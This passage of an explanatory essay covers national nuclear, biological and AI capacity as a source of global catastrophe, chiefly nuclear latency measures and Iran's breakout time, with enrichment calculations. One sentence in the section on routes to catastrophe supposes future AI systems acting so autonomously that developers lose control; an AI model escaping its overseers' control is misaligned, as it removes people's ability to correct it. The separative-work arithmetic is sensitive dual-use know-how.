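# National Nuclear, Biological and AI Capacity as a Source of Global Catastrophic Risk

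## What national technical capacity is and how it can endanger the world

A country's technical capacity is the set of facilities, materials, people and organisations that it could use to build a dangerous technology. It includes uranium enrichment plants, virus laboratories, data centres full of specialised chips, and the engineers and scientists who know how to run them. Much of this capacity is only ever used to produce electricity, vaccines or software. Security analysts study it because one country's hostile decision or serious mistake, especially in nuclear technology, biology or artificial intelligence (AI), could hurt people in many other countries.

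Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm to people across much of the world. The U.S. Code defines it somewhat more strictly, requiring an event grave enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, and it reserves "existential risk" for outcomes that end in human extinction. The statute's examples of such threats include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. Nuclear war, severe pandemics and AI were among the six global hazards that RAND, an American research organisation, assessed in 2024. Most bad events in these fields fall far short of a global catastrophe. A nuclear explosion in one city would be horrific, but it would become a global catastrophe only if a wider war or some other worldwide disruption followed.

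### Capacity, possession and use

Latent capacity is a country's ability to build a weapon it has not built. For nuclear weapons this is usually called latency, which Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, define as having a working plant that enriches uranium or reprocesses plutonium. By their count, 32 states have had such a plant at some point, and only 10 have ever obtained nuclear weapons. Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all enrich uranium today but have no nuclear weapons (RSIS, *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation*, 2026).

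To get from such a plant to a weapon, the country would have to make weapons-grade material, design and assemble a device that explodes as intended, and find a way to deliver it. Using the weapon would take a separate decision. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) estimates the total at about 12,241. No state has used one in war since 1945.

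National technical capacity is hard to interpret because most of it is dual-use, meaning usable for both peaceful and harmful purposes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and RSIS reads that right as covering enrichment for civilian ends. On that reading, a civilian enrichment plant is lawful even though it could also produce material for a bomb. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, argue that this ambiguity leaves other governments uncertain about what the plant's owner intends. AI is also dual-use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the example of a system that helps defenders find weaknesses in their software and could help attackers exploit them faster.

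Intent is a government's decision, or conditional plan, to build or use a weapon. A government may also hedge, keeping the option of a weapon open without deciding to build one. Some specialists would include intent in the definition of latency. *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, the outline of a modelling project at Texas A&M University, defines latency as the time a state would need to develop a deliverable weapon, and includes the state's motivation in its measure of that time. The Strategist's *Nuclear latency and the future strategic environment* likewise recommends a definition that covers both capability and intent.

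Counting leaders' desire for a weapon as part of a country's capacity is reasonable when forecasting when that country might have a bomb, since a government in no hurry will take longer. It works badly for judging whether capacity is dangerous. A country would score as more capable partly because its leaders wanted a weapon, so any link between capacity and danger would be built into the measure. It is better to measure capacity and intent separately.

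### The technology in brief

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction of a bomb, and only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In the most common method, operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, and this gas goes on to the next centrifuge. Most power reactors use fuel that is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Uranium is highly enriched at 20 per cent or more, and weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators rearrange the centrifuges or feed the product through again.

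The plutonium path starts in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Operators then extract the plutonium by reprocessing the used fuel. Working by remote control behind heavy shielding, they chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. Some countries do this to make new reactor fuel.

Biology has no close equivalent of fissile material. Dangerous microbes occur in nature, and a hospital may have them in its patients. The skill to grow, handle and alter them reliably is harder to come by. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and working beside others and cannot get from written instructions alone. The most visible part of a country's capacity is its high-containment laboratories. Biologists grade laboratories on four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work on open benches with microbes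 that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 adds precautions for agents of moderate hazard. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and its ventilation draws air inwards so that microbes do not drift out. At level 4, which is for Ebola and similar viruses, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. The grade describes how well a building keeps microbes in. It does not show why staff are working on them, since a vaccine programme and a weapons programme might need the same kind of laboratory.

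Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training a leading model often takes months and a very large amount of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. That is why the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips, and of the equipment for making them, to China. The trained model's weights are a computer file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, which takes far less compute than training it did, or retrain it to remove the limits its developer put in.

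### Three routes from capacity to catastrophe

The most familiar route is deliberate weapons work. During the Second World War the United States built enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and within a few years used their uranium in the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Federation of American Scientists offers a rule of thumb that threat equals intent multiplied by capability, so there is no threat if either is zero. In his RSIS commentary, Alvin Chew concludes that dampening a country's wish for nuclear weapons matters more than curbing its latency. He has a point about deliberate weapons work, but a new or frightened government can decide in weeks that it wants weapons, whereas enrichment plants take years to build. A capable country with no intent today may therefore become a threat with little warning.

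The multiplication doesn't work for accidents, which can do damage even when intent is zero. In 1978, a year after the world's last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England died of the disease. A laboratory in her building held the virus for research. She infected only her mother, who survived, and health officials stopped the outbreak there. Nobody had intended any harm, and a few more contacts would have been enough to make the outcome worse.

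The Federation of American Scientists draws here on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. According to this theory, small failures in a complex and tightly connected system will sometimes combine faster than its operators can understand them, even when no one has been careless. AI adds a possibility that is hard to classify as an accident. Some researchers expect future systems to act so autonomously that their developers could lose control of them, and the system itself would then be the threat. The likelihood of this is disputed, but it would not require any government to want a catastrophe.

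Capacity can also spread to others. The Soviet Union helped China build its nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s, and China later helped Pakistan, as New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* recounts. Centrifuge parts from Pakistan then reached Iran through the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan. The government that first shares its capacity may have no plan to attack anyone, and it has little control over what happens two countries later. Materials, trained people and published methods can all spread this way, and software can spread much more cheaply. The Federation observes that even fairly unsophisticated groups can now use AI for analysis and planning that once required a well-funded institution. Spread also increases the risk from the other two routes. The Global Challenges Foundation warns that wider access to dual-use tools, materials and expertise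 in chemistry and biology raises the risk of both mistakes and misuse.

### How the three fields differ

Which route matters most depends on the field, and the table sets out the main reasons.

| | Nuclear technology | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce input** | Fissile material and the plants that make it | Skilled people with tacit knowledge; for some agents, the strain itself | Compute, and the engineers who can use it well |
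| **What an outsider can see** | Reactors, large plants and declared stocks; a small hidden centrifuge hall is much harder to find | Buildings, equipment orders and publications; rarely what is in the freezers or why | Large data centres, chip purchases and released models; rarely the purpose of a training run |
| **Does the product copy itself?** | No. Each weapon needs more material | Yes. Microbes multiply, and contagious ones pass from person to person | Not normally, but people can copy the weights at almost no cost |
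| **Who holds the capacity** | Mostly states and firms under close state control | State, university and company laboratories | Mostly companies |

The scale of possible harm depends most on whether the thing causing it can copy itself. A country needs more fissile material for each bomb it adds, so the possible damage grows with the stockpile. A contagious microbe has no such limit, and the size of an outbreak depends on how easily the microbe passes between people and how quickly health services respond. A laboratory accident can therefore be far more serious than the laboratory's size would suggest. The nearest precedent for AI is ordinary malicious software. NotPetya, which attackers released in 2017, spread automatically between connected networks and, as the Federation notes, did damage far beyond its original target.

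When analysts speak of American or Chinese AI capacity, they mostly mean companies that operate in those countries. The managers of these companies may care most about performance, market share or speed of release. A government can regulate a firm or try to take it over, but the government's intent is distinct from the firm's, and the rule that multiplies intent by capability does not specify which to use. Nuclear programmes raise this difficulty much less often, because a government nearly always backs them.

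### What a country could do, what it means to do, and what others can check

These three questions apply to any country's capacity, and their answers can differ widely. By the account of Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, Iran in 2026 had lost much of its capacity, but its leaders still wanted it back. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it again in late February 2026. In March, Gabbard gave a Senate committee written testimony that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. Under questioning, she stood by this but added that Iran had kept the intention to rebuild, according to Jewish Insider's *Iranian regime is ‘intact but largely degraded’ amid strikes* (2026).

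A country can want an enrichment plant without having decided to build a bomb. In the same written testimony, quoted in Newsmax's *Tulsi Gabbard Pressed on Iran at Threats Hearing* (2026), Gabbard said US agencies were watching for early signs of whether Iran's leaders would authorise a weapons programme. Iran has long denied seeking one. Gabbard's evidence deserves some caution because she was speaking for a government at war with Iran, and because in her spoken opening statement that day she had described Iran as trying to recover from the damage.

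The third question went unanswered. Before the June 2025 strikes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear activity, had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran shut the inspectors out of its key sites after the strikes. In November 2026, the agency could not verify where that uranium was or what state it was in, and could not rule out that some had gone to other uses, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Of the three fields, only nuclear technology has an international inspectorate.

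## Counting the countries that could build a nuclear weapon

Published counts of the countries that could build a nuclear weapon run from five to 69. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) compares several of them. The highest comes from Frank Barnaby, who in 2004 implied that any country with a civil nuclear programme had the capacity. In 2010, Nelson and Sprecher counted only countries without nuclear weapons that could make nuclear fuel in large production plants, which left Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. The counts differ mostly because researchers disagree about how much of a weapons programme a country must already have to count as capable.

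### Indexes of industry and expertise

Stephen Meyer, in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984), asked whether a country that acquires the technical means to make nuclear weapons must eventually make them. To answer that, he had to establish which countries had the means, and when. He worked out what a basic weapons programme would require and chose ten indicators covering raw materials, heavy industry, electricity and expertise.

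No government publishes the number of its engineers who could help build a nuclear weapon, so Meyer used proxies for expertise. If a country had run a research reactor (a small reactor for experiments and training) for three years, he assumed it had enough nuclear engineers. If it manufactured cars, or assembled them and also made radios and television sets, he assumed it had enough specialists in explosives and electronics. By these tests, 34 countries could have built a nuclear weapon in 1982. Most of them never did, and Meyer concluded that political and military factors, not technology, explained which countries went ahead.

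Richard Stoll later extended the data to 1992 and counted 48 capable countries. Ten more years of industrial growth may account for part of the rise, but Stoll had also changed a rule. Meyer required a country to have its own uranium deposits, while Stoll assumed that any country could buy uranium on the world market, so a lack of uranium no longer ruled a country out. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, objects that this change was hidden. Stoll concluded from the resulting data that once a country had latent capacity, denying it nuclear weapons would be very difficult and perhaps impossible.

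Jo and Gartzke (2007) rebuilt the index for 192 countries, with data up to 2002. They dropped three of Meyer's indicators because nearly every country could meet them, and they brought back a uranium test in a looser form. Jo and Gartzke's *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (2006) gives the two sets of tests side by side. (Sagan's list of the three discarded indicators is slightly different.)

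| What a weapons programme needs | Meyer's test | Jo and Gartzke's test |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Known deposits | Known deposits, or uranium already produced |
| Mining experience | Workforce in mining or quarrying | Dropped |
| Metallurgists | Steel production | Steel or aluminium production |
| Graphite for reactors | Coal coking or oil distilling | Dropped |
| Chemical engineers | Nitric or sulphuric acid production | Same |
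| Nitric acid | Nitrogen fertiliser production | Same |
| Nuclear engineers, physicists and chemists | Three years of running a reactor | Same |
| Explosives and electronics specialists | Production of vehicles and of radios or televisions | Same |
| Construction materials | Cement production | Dropped |
| Electricity | At least 200 megawatts of capacity | Same, or an equivalent output |

A country gets one point for each test it passes, so scores run from zero to seven. Any amount of steel production earns the point, because Jo and Gartzke saw no clear place to set a threshold. The revision changed the results very little. The new index has a correlation of 0.987 with Meyer's, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so any serious fault in Meyer's approach probably remains in theirs.

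### Where the indexes go wrong

Sagan checked the scores against countries with well-documented nuclear histories. In 2001 North Korea scored four out of seven, failing the tests for three things: chemical engineers, nitric acid, and explosives and electronics specialists. By then it had already separated plutonium from the fuel of its Yongbyon reactor and was a major exporter of long-range missiles. It conducted its first nuclear test five years later. Trinidad and Tobago had no uranium and had never run a research reactor, but it scored five because it passed all the other tests.

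North Korea's low score comes from the assumption that civilian production figures reveal a country's skills. Jo and Gartzke took most of these figures from the United Nations' statistical yearbooks, and North Korea publishes very little about its economy. It inherited a large nitrogen fertiliser works at Hungnam from Japanese rule, so it probably lost at least some points because data were missing. The proxy for explosives and electronics is worse, because a country whose best engineers work on missiles instead of television sets will appear to have no skilled engineers.

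Trinidad's high score has a different cause. Adding up the points treats every item as a substitute for every other, so Trinidad's steel, fertiliser and electricity made up for its lack of uranium and reactors, even though a real weapons programme cannot succeed without fissile material.

Stoll avoided this problem by treating every indicator as a necessary condition, but his method still misjudged North Korea. The IAEA found that North Korea had removed fuel rods containing plutonium from Yongbyon in 1989, 1990 and 1991, yet Stoll's data for 1992 classed it as unable to build a bomb because it failed the tests for chemistry and electronics. When every indicator is required, a low score on one unreliable proxy is enough to rule a country out.

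The South African result is the hardest to defend. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and, after dismantling them, still held between 450 and 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 2002. Yet in Jo and Gartzke's data it lacked the full capability to build a nuclear weapon. It failed the tests for chemical engineers and nitric acid, which left it with five points, the same as Trinidad. Their codebook separately lists South Africa as having nuclear weapons from 1979 to 1991. The contradiction arises because none of the seven tests checks whether a country has fissile material, a plant to make it, or any experience of building a bomb.

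The same gap also allows weak candidates to score highly. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the highest possible score in 2001. Each had a research reactor, which satisfied the test for nuclear engineers, but none had a nuclear power station or any means of making fissile material.

Sagan thinks the indexes confuse self-sufficiency with latency. Self-sufficiency is how far a country could run a long weapons programme without outside help, while latency, in the strict sense, is how quickly it could build a weapon from where it stands now. Steel and fertiliser have some bearing on self-sufficiency. New Paradigms Forum uses a similar idea when it argues that almost any reasonably sophisticated country could, in theory, build a weapon if it wanted to. That may well be true over several decades. But no country has built nuclear weapons alone. Even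 the United States and the Soviet Union had help from foreign scientists or spies, so self-sufficiency is an odd thing to require.

### What ElBaradei said about 40 countries

The best-known figure comes from a September 2004 speech that many people have misquoted. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told its General Conference that by some estimates "40 countries or more now have the know-how to produce nuclear weapons", and that "if they have the required fissile material", the world was relying mainly on their good intentions. He was repeating other people's estimates of how many countries had the knowledge, and his warning applied only to those that also had the fissile material, which most of them did not.

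Accounts of ElBaradei's statement soon dropped his condition about fissile material. The Seattle Times' *U.N. official says 40 nations capable of making nukes* (2004) began by reporting that more than 40 countries could retool their peaceful programmes to make weapons. The New York Sun's *IAEA Watchdog* quoted his words on know-how and good intentions but left out the words about fissile material that linked them. By 2005 Greenpeace was saying he had claimed that 35 to 40 countries could build nuclear weapons within several months. Fuhrmann and Tkach also list his figure of 40 as a count of countries capable of building a weapon, citing the page where Sagan explains this mistake.

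Several writers also misreported a remark that ElBaradei made in 2006 about "virtual nuclear weapon States". He warned that another 20 or 30 countries might reach that position if enrichment and reprocessing kept spreading under national control. The writers reported that 20 or 30 such countries already existed.

### Counting enrichment and reprocessing plants

If fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, the obvious alternative is to count the plants that can make it. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted them for 1939 to 2012. They began with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, because they thought a country without one was very unlikely to manage enrichment or reprocessing. They then searched for these plants country by country in trade journals, IAEA records and other open sources.

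The researchers set fairly strict rules for evidence. A plant needed at least two independent sources to enter the dataset, and most had five or more. They ruled a country out only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such a plant. They defined a plant generously, counting it from the start of construction even if nobody finished it. They counted two technologies on one site as two plants, and they counted a plant again if it moved, so Iran's early enrichment work appears once at a workshop in Tehran and again at Natanz.

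They found 241 plants in 31 countries. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* describes a later version with 253 plants. The count of 31 countries is close to Whitlark and Mehta's figure of 32. Both are totals for the whole nuclear age, so they include the countries that now have nuclear weapons and countries that closed their plants long ago. In 1987, the peak year, only 22 countries had a plant in operation, including the nuclear powers.

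The method avoids the worst errors of the indexes. It counts North Korea and South Africa as capable, but not Trinidad or Colombia. As Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge, it can miss secret plants. Of the 31 countries, 21 built at least one plant in secret, and the dataset can include a secret plant only if it was later discovered.

### What a count of plants leaves out

Plants differ enormously in size. About 40 per cent of those in the dataset are laboratories, usually built to show that a technique works. Algeria qualifies through a single laboratory-sized hot cell, a shielded room where technicians handle radioactive material by remote control. A simple count of countries gives it the same weight as Japan. Fuhrmann and Tkach record the size of every plant, however, and suggest that analysts who think laboratories too small can exclude them.

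They also record whether a plant is under safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. At the end of 2012, about half of the plants were under IAEA or regional safeguards. A plant under safeguards can still produce bomb material, but inspections give other governments a chance to notice.

The dataset omits stocks of material that a country has already made, which can matter more than the plants, as Iran's unaccounted-for enriched uranium shows. It also omits the skill to design a working weapon and the missiles and aircraft to deliver one. Japan and South Korea show how much these omissions can matter.

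Whitlark and Mehta call Japan arguably the most advanced of the latent states. It enriches uranium at Rokkasho, in the north of the main island. A reprocessing plant next door is designed to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Construction began in 1993, and in 2024 the plant's owner postponed completion for the twenty-seventh time, to the year ending in March 2027. A count that includes plants from the first day of construction includes this one, whether or not it is finished.

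The count does not include Japan's plutonium. The Japanese government reported owning about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024. Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel, held most of it, and a little under 9 tonnes was in Japan. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the threshold at which it cannot rule out that a weapon could be made, and the stock in Japan is roughly a thousand times that. The plutonium comes from power reactors, which makes it harder to use in a weapon but not unusable, and it is under IAEA safeguards.

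How quickly Japan could turn this into weapons depends on the kind of weapon it wanted. Outside observers often say it would need six months to a year. Sagan cites a reported internal Japanese government study, made after North Korea's first test, that estimated three to five years. The study assumed a more demanding goal, with a new breeder reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and a prototype warhead small enough to fit on a missile. Japan builds large solid-fuel rockets to launch satellites, but it has no ballistic missiles in service.

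South Korea is nearly the reverse. *Nuclear Newcomers Club*, by the Russian research organisation PIR Center, puts it among the most obvious candidates to become the next nuclear-weapon state. The country makes steel, cars, televisions and fertiliser on a huge scale, runs more than two dozen power reactors, and would score at or near the maximum on any index like Meyer's. It also has a large force of ballistic missiles. But as PIR Center notes, it has no uranium mines, enrichment plant or reprocessing plant. Its used reactor fuel contains tonnes of plutonium, but it has no working facility to extract it.

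South Korea scores zero on a count of production plants operating today. A count that included past laboratory work could easily add it, because South Korean scientists separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000. Its position may also change, since the United States said in November 2025 that it would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. A new enrichment plant would put the country on every list of this kind, although its industry and engineers would be much the same as before.

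### Whether to use a single measure at all

Sagan doubts that better data would solve the problem. He concludes that any general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera", because countries that start from the same technical threshold will take different lengths of time to reach a weapon. Some of the reasons are political, and no list of factories or plants would reveal them. Elena Ceaușescu, the wife of Romania's president, ran its unsuccessful weapons programme and chose scientists largely by whether they would promote her for a Nobel Prize. President Nasser kept Egypt's programme short of money in the 1960s, partly because its head was an ally of his main rival.

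This would be hard to correct by marking down badly run countries. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that highly personal dictatorships are slower to master nuclear technology and fail more often. Romania and Libya fit his argument, but North Korea, which he also puts in this group, produced fissile material and tested a bomb despite sanctions. Iraq under Saddam Hussein was corrupt, and its officials exaggerated their progress out of fear. Even so, inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War that it had come much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated.

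Some important claims, however, cannot be tested without comparable figures for many countries. One is that the ability to build nuclear weapons has spread so widely that controlling the technology no longer does much good. Hymans relied on Stoll's rising totals when he argued that such controls were losing their value. Jo and Gartzke concluded, partly from their own index, that enthusiasm for the Non-Proliferation Treaty was misplaced. Yet Fuhrmann and Tkach found that the number of countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants had stayed fairly level since the early 1970s, while ordinary industry and small reactors had spread. This finding, which required a common measure across countries, supports Sagan's own defence of the treaty.

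Researchers also need such a measure to study whether latent capacity deters attack. Fuhrmann's *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) treats this as an open question. But researchers can compare countries without scoring them. Open Nuclear Network's *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes* (2026) compares North Korea's programme with those of nine other countries and concludes that such programmes each have their own context but are rarely without precedent. This approach keeps the detail that Sagan wants, but it takes a lot of work for each country, and all nine of those countries succeeded in building a weapon.

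Sagan's objection is convincing against using a count to estimate how soon a country could have a bomb, but much weaker against using one to find the countries that have already dealt with the hardest step. For that second purpose, a count of enrichment and reprocessing plants is clearly better than an index of industry, provided that it gives the year and excludes laboratories. Analysts should then record a country's stocks of fissile material, the scale of its plants, its inspections, its weapon-design work and its missiles separately, because adding them into one score would repeat the mistake that put Trinidad ahead of North Korea.

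## How long a nuclear weapon would take

Analysts usually judge how soon a country could have a bomb by its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon after deciding to do so. Before the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, published estimates of Iran's breakout time were about a week. But countries that started weapons programmes after 1970 and succeeded took about 17 years on average. Both figures are defensible because breakout time leaves out most of the work those countries had to do.

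### Breakout, a usable weapon and a secret plant

Breakout time ends once the country has the material. The country must still turn it into metal parts and build the rest of the weapon. The IAEA estimates how long the first step takes, which it calls the conversion time. Its estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and one to three weeks for a pure compound of either. Low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months because the country has to enrich it first.

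These times are close to a minimum. The agency assumes that the country has already built the necessary workshops, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested every non-nuclear part. It also leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. The physicist John Holdren, once President Obama's science adviser, considers the whole job in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). He reports that respectable estimates for Iran run from a month to a year after it has the material.

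Breakout normally means using plants that other governments know about. Analysts call using a secret plant "sneakout". Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, estimates how long enrichment would take at an imaginary secret site with 3,132 centrifuges, but leaves out the time to build and equip it. The real time would be far longer if Iran still had to build the site. If the site were already finished, the estimate might be about right, and nobody outside would know that the work had begun. Sneakout is a realistic possibility in general, since most of the countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's count built at least one plant in secret.

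The useful figure for other governments is how much time they would have left after noticing a breakout. The IAEA (2025) reports that in July 2025 it reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. A breakout lasting a week could be over by then. However, The Business Times reports that inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes, so they would probably have noticed much sooner.

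### How much material counts as one weapon

To calculate a breakout time, analysts need to decide how much material is enough. Most use the IAEA's threshold, called a significant quantity. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms, the figure already used to gauge Japan's stock. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in about 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent.

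The significant quantity, which the IAEA uses to plan inspections, is more than the minimum a bomb needs, although people often describe it as that minimum. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the figure includes an allowance for material lost during manufacture. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions and uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore calls the agency chronically underfunded. The IAEA's figure therefore reflects budget limits as well as physics, and a country might need somewhat less material than a breakout estimate assumes.

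### How to calculate the work

The usual measure of enrichment effort is the separative work unit. According to MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), the number of units is proportional to the total flow of material through an ideal plant, and so to the equipment and energy the plant needs. Dividing the number of units a job requires by the number a plant can deliver in a year gives the time the job would take, in years.

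An enrichment plant takes in feed and splits it into product, which has more uranium-235, and waste, which has less. Engineers call the waste "tails". If F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and waste, and f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, nothing is lost overall:

F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

From these two equations the analyst can work out how much feed each kilogram of product requires:

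F / P = (p − w) / (f − w)

The next step uses a value function, which puts a number on how thoroughly sorted a mixture is. For a fraction x of uranium-235, with ln meaning the natural logarithm, it is:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. Separative work is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

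S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium from 0.711 to 90 per cent and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. Each kilogram of product requires about 218.2 kilograms of feed and leaves about 217.2 kilograms of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 separative work units. Holdren gets 202 with the same tails, mainly because he enriches to 93 per cent.

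The table applies the same method to one significant quantity. Every row assumes a product enriched to 90 per cent and tails at 0.3 per cent.

| Starting material | Uranium needed (kg) | Work still to do (units) | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 6,060 | 5,360 | None |
| 5% | 530 | 1,540 | 71% |
| 20% | 126 | 513 | 90% |
| 60% | 42 | 126 | 98% |

### Why the early stages take most of the effort

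A country with ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 5 per cent, has therefore done more than two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium to the 90 per cent used in bombs. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) similarly gives 70 per cent for this stage, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort.

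Enrichment removes most of the unwanted uranium-238 at the start, which leaves the plant much less material to process later. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. If a plant removes 860 of the uranium-238 atoms, 140 atoms remain, and 5 per cent of them are uranium-235. Removing another 105 raises the share to 20 per cent, about 23 more raises it to roughly 60 per cent, and only four more raises it to nearly 90 per cent. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, and the work does not fall quite as steeply as the number of atoms.

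This is why an enrichment plant too small to fuel a power reactor can be large enough for a weapons program. One large power reactor needs about 146,000 units of separative work a year, by Holdren's calculation. That much work could produce about 27 significant quantities from natural uranium. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran could deliver an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 units a year. This was too little to fuel its one power reactor, at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel. Even the lower figure would have been enough for 11 significant quantities a year from natural uranium, and for many more from material Iran had already enriched.

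### Iran's breakout time before the strikes

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its enrichment. The Obama administration estimated that the deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The formula gives roughly the same answer. The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges. Holdren puts that type at 0.8 to 1 unit a year each, which gives a total capacity of about 4,000 to 5,000 units a year. Iran could also keep about 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 3.67 per cent. If it had used all of that as feed, producing one significant quantity would have taken about 4,400 more units of work, or around a year's operation. This calculation leaves out any centrifuges that Iran might have brought out of storage, which would shorten the time, and the delays of rearranging the plant, which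 would lengthen it.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. It started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) estimated that by November 2024 Iran could make its first 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in a week or less, using only part of its 60 per cent stock and four groups of advanced centrifuges. The Institute thought Iran could make enough for almost ten weapons in a month if it used everything it had.

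Two changes had shortened Iran's breakout time. Starting with uranium enriched to 60 per cent instead of 3.67 per cent reduced the remaining work for one weapon about thirty-five-fold, and Iran's enrichment capacity was at least twelve times what the deal had allowed. Dividing the work by the full capacity gives a breakout time of less than a day, but operators would need longer than that just to rearrange the plant and start feeding uranium into it. Once breakout time is down to about a week, further enrichment does little to shorten it in practice, but it increases the number of weapons the country could make soon afterwards.

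Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was 408.6 kilograms in mid-May 2025, up 133.8 kilograms since the IAEA's February report, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). The IAEA considers about 42 kilograms at 60 per cent, which contains about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, theoretically enough for one bomb if enriched further. By that measure, Iran had added enough for roughly three bombs in about three months.

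Just before the June strikes, Iran's stock was 440.9 kilograms. At 42 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for 10.5 bombs, which explains why Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that Iran could make as many as ten. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

Other experts give different estimates of how many weapons the stock could make. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, estimates nine. Holdren assumes less material per weapon and estimates 11 to 14. Goldston calculates that enriching the whole stock to 90 per cent needs only 564 more units of enrichment work, while Holdren's figure for 93 per cent is about 1,500. Most of this gap comes from how much uranium-235 is left in the waste, or tails. Holdren assumes tails of 0.3 per cent uranium-235,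 but Goldston's figure matches a plant with tails of about 20 per cent. Leaving more uranium-235 in the tails is why Goldston gets nine weapons rather than ten, but it more than halves the work.

Goldston's assumption is more realistic for a government in a hurry. He calculates that one group of 175 IR-6 centrifuges, an advanced Iranian model, could produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon every 25 days. With tails of 0.3 per cent, it would take about 50 days. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the country can therefore publish breakout times that differ by a factor of two, so an estimate is hard to compare with others unless it states the tails it assumes.

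### Why the arithmetic stopped working in June 2025

The strikes removed the information these estimates relied on. They destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). The missing 60 per cent stock was uranium hexafluoride, which operators can feed straight into centrifuges. The Business Times reports that about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium was also unaccounted for in November 2026. Goldston estimates that Iran's pre-strike stocks of less enriched uranium had taken about as much work to produce as the 60 per cent stock.

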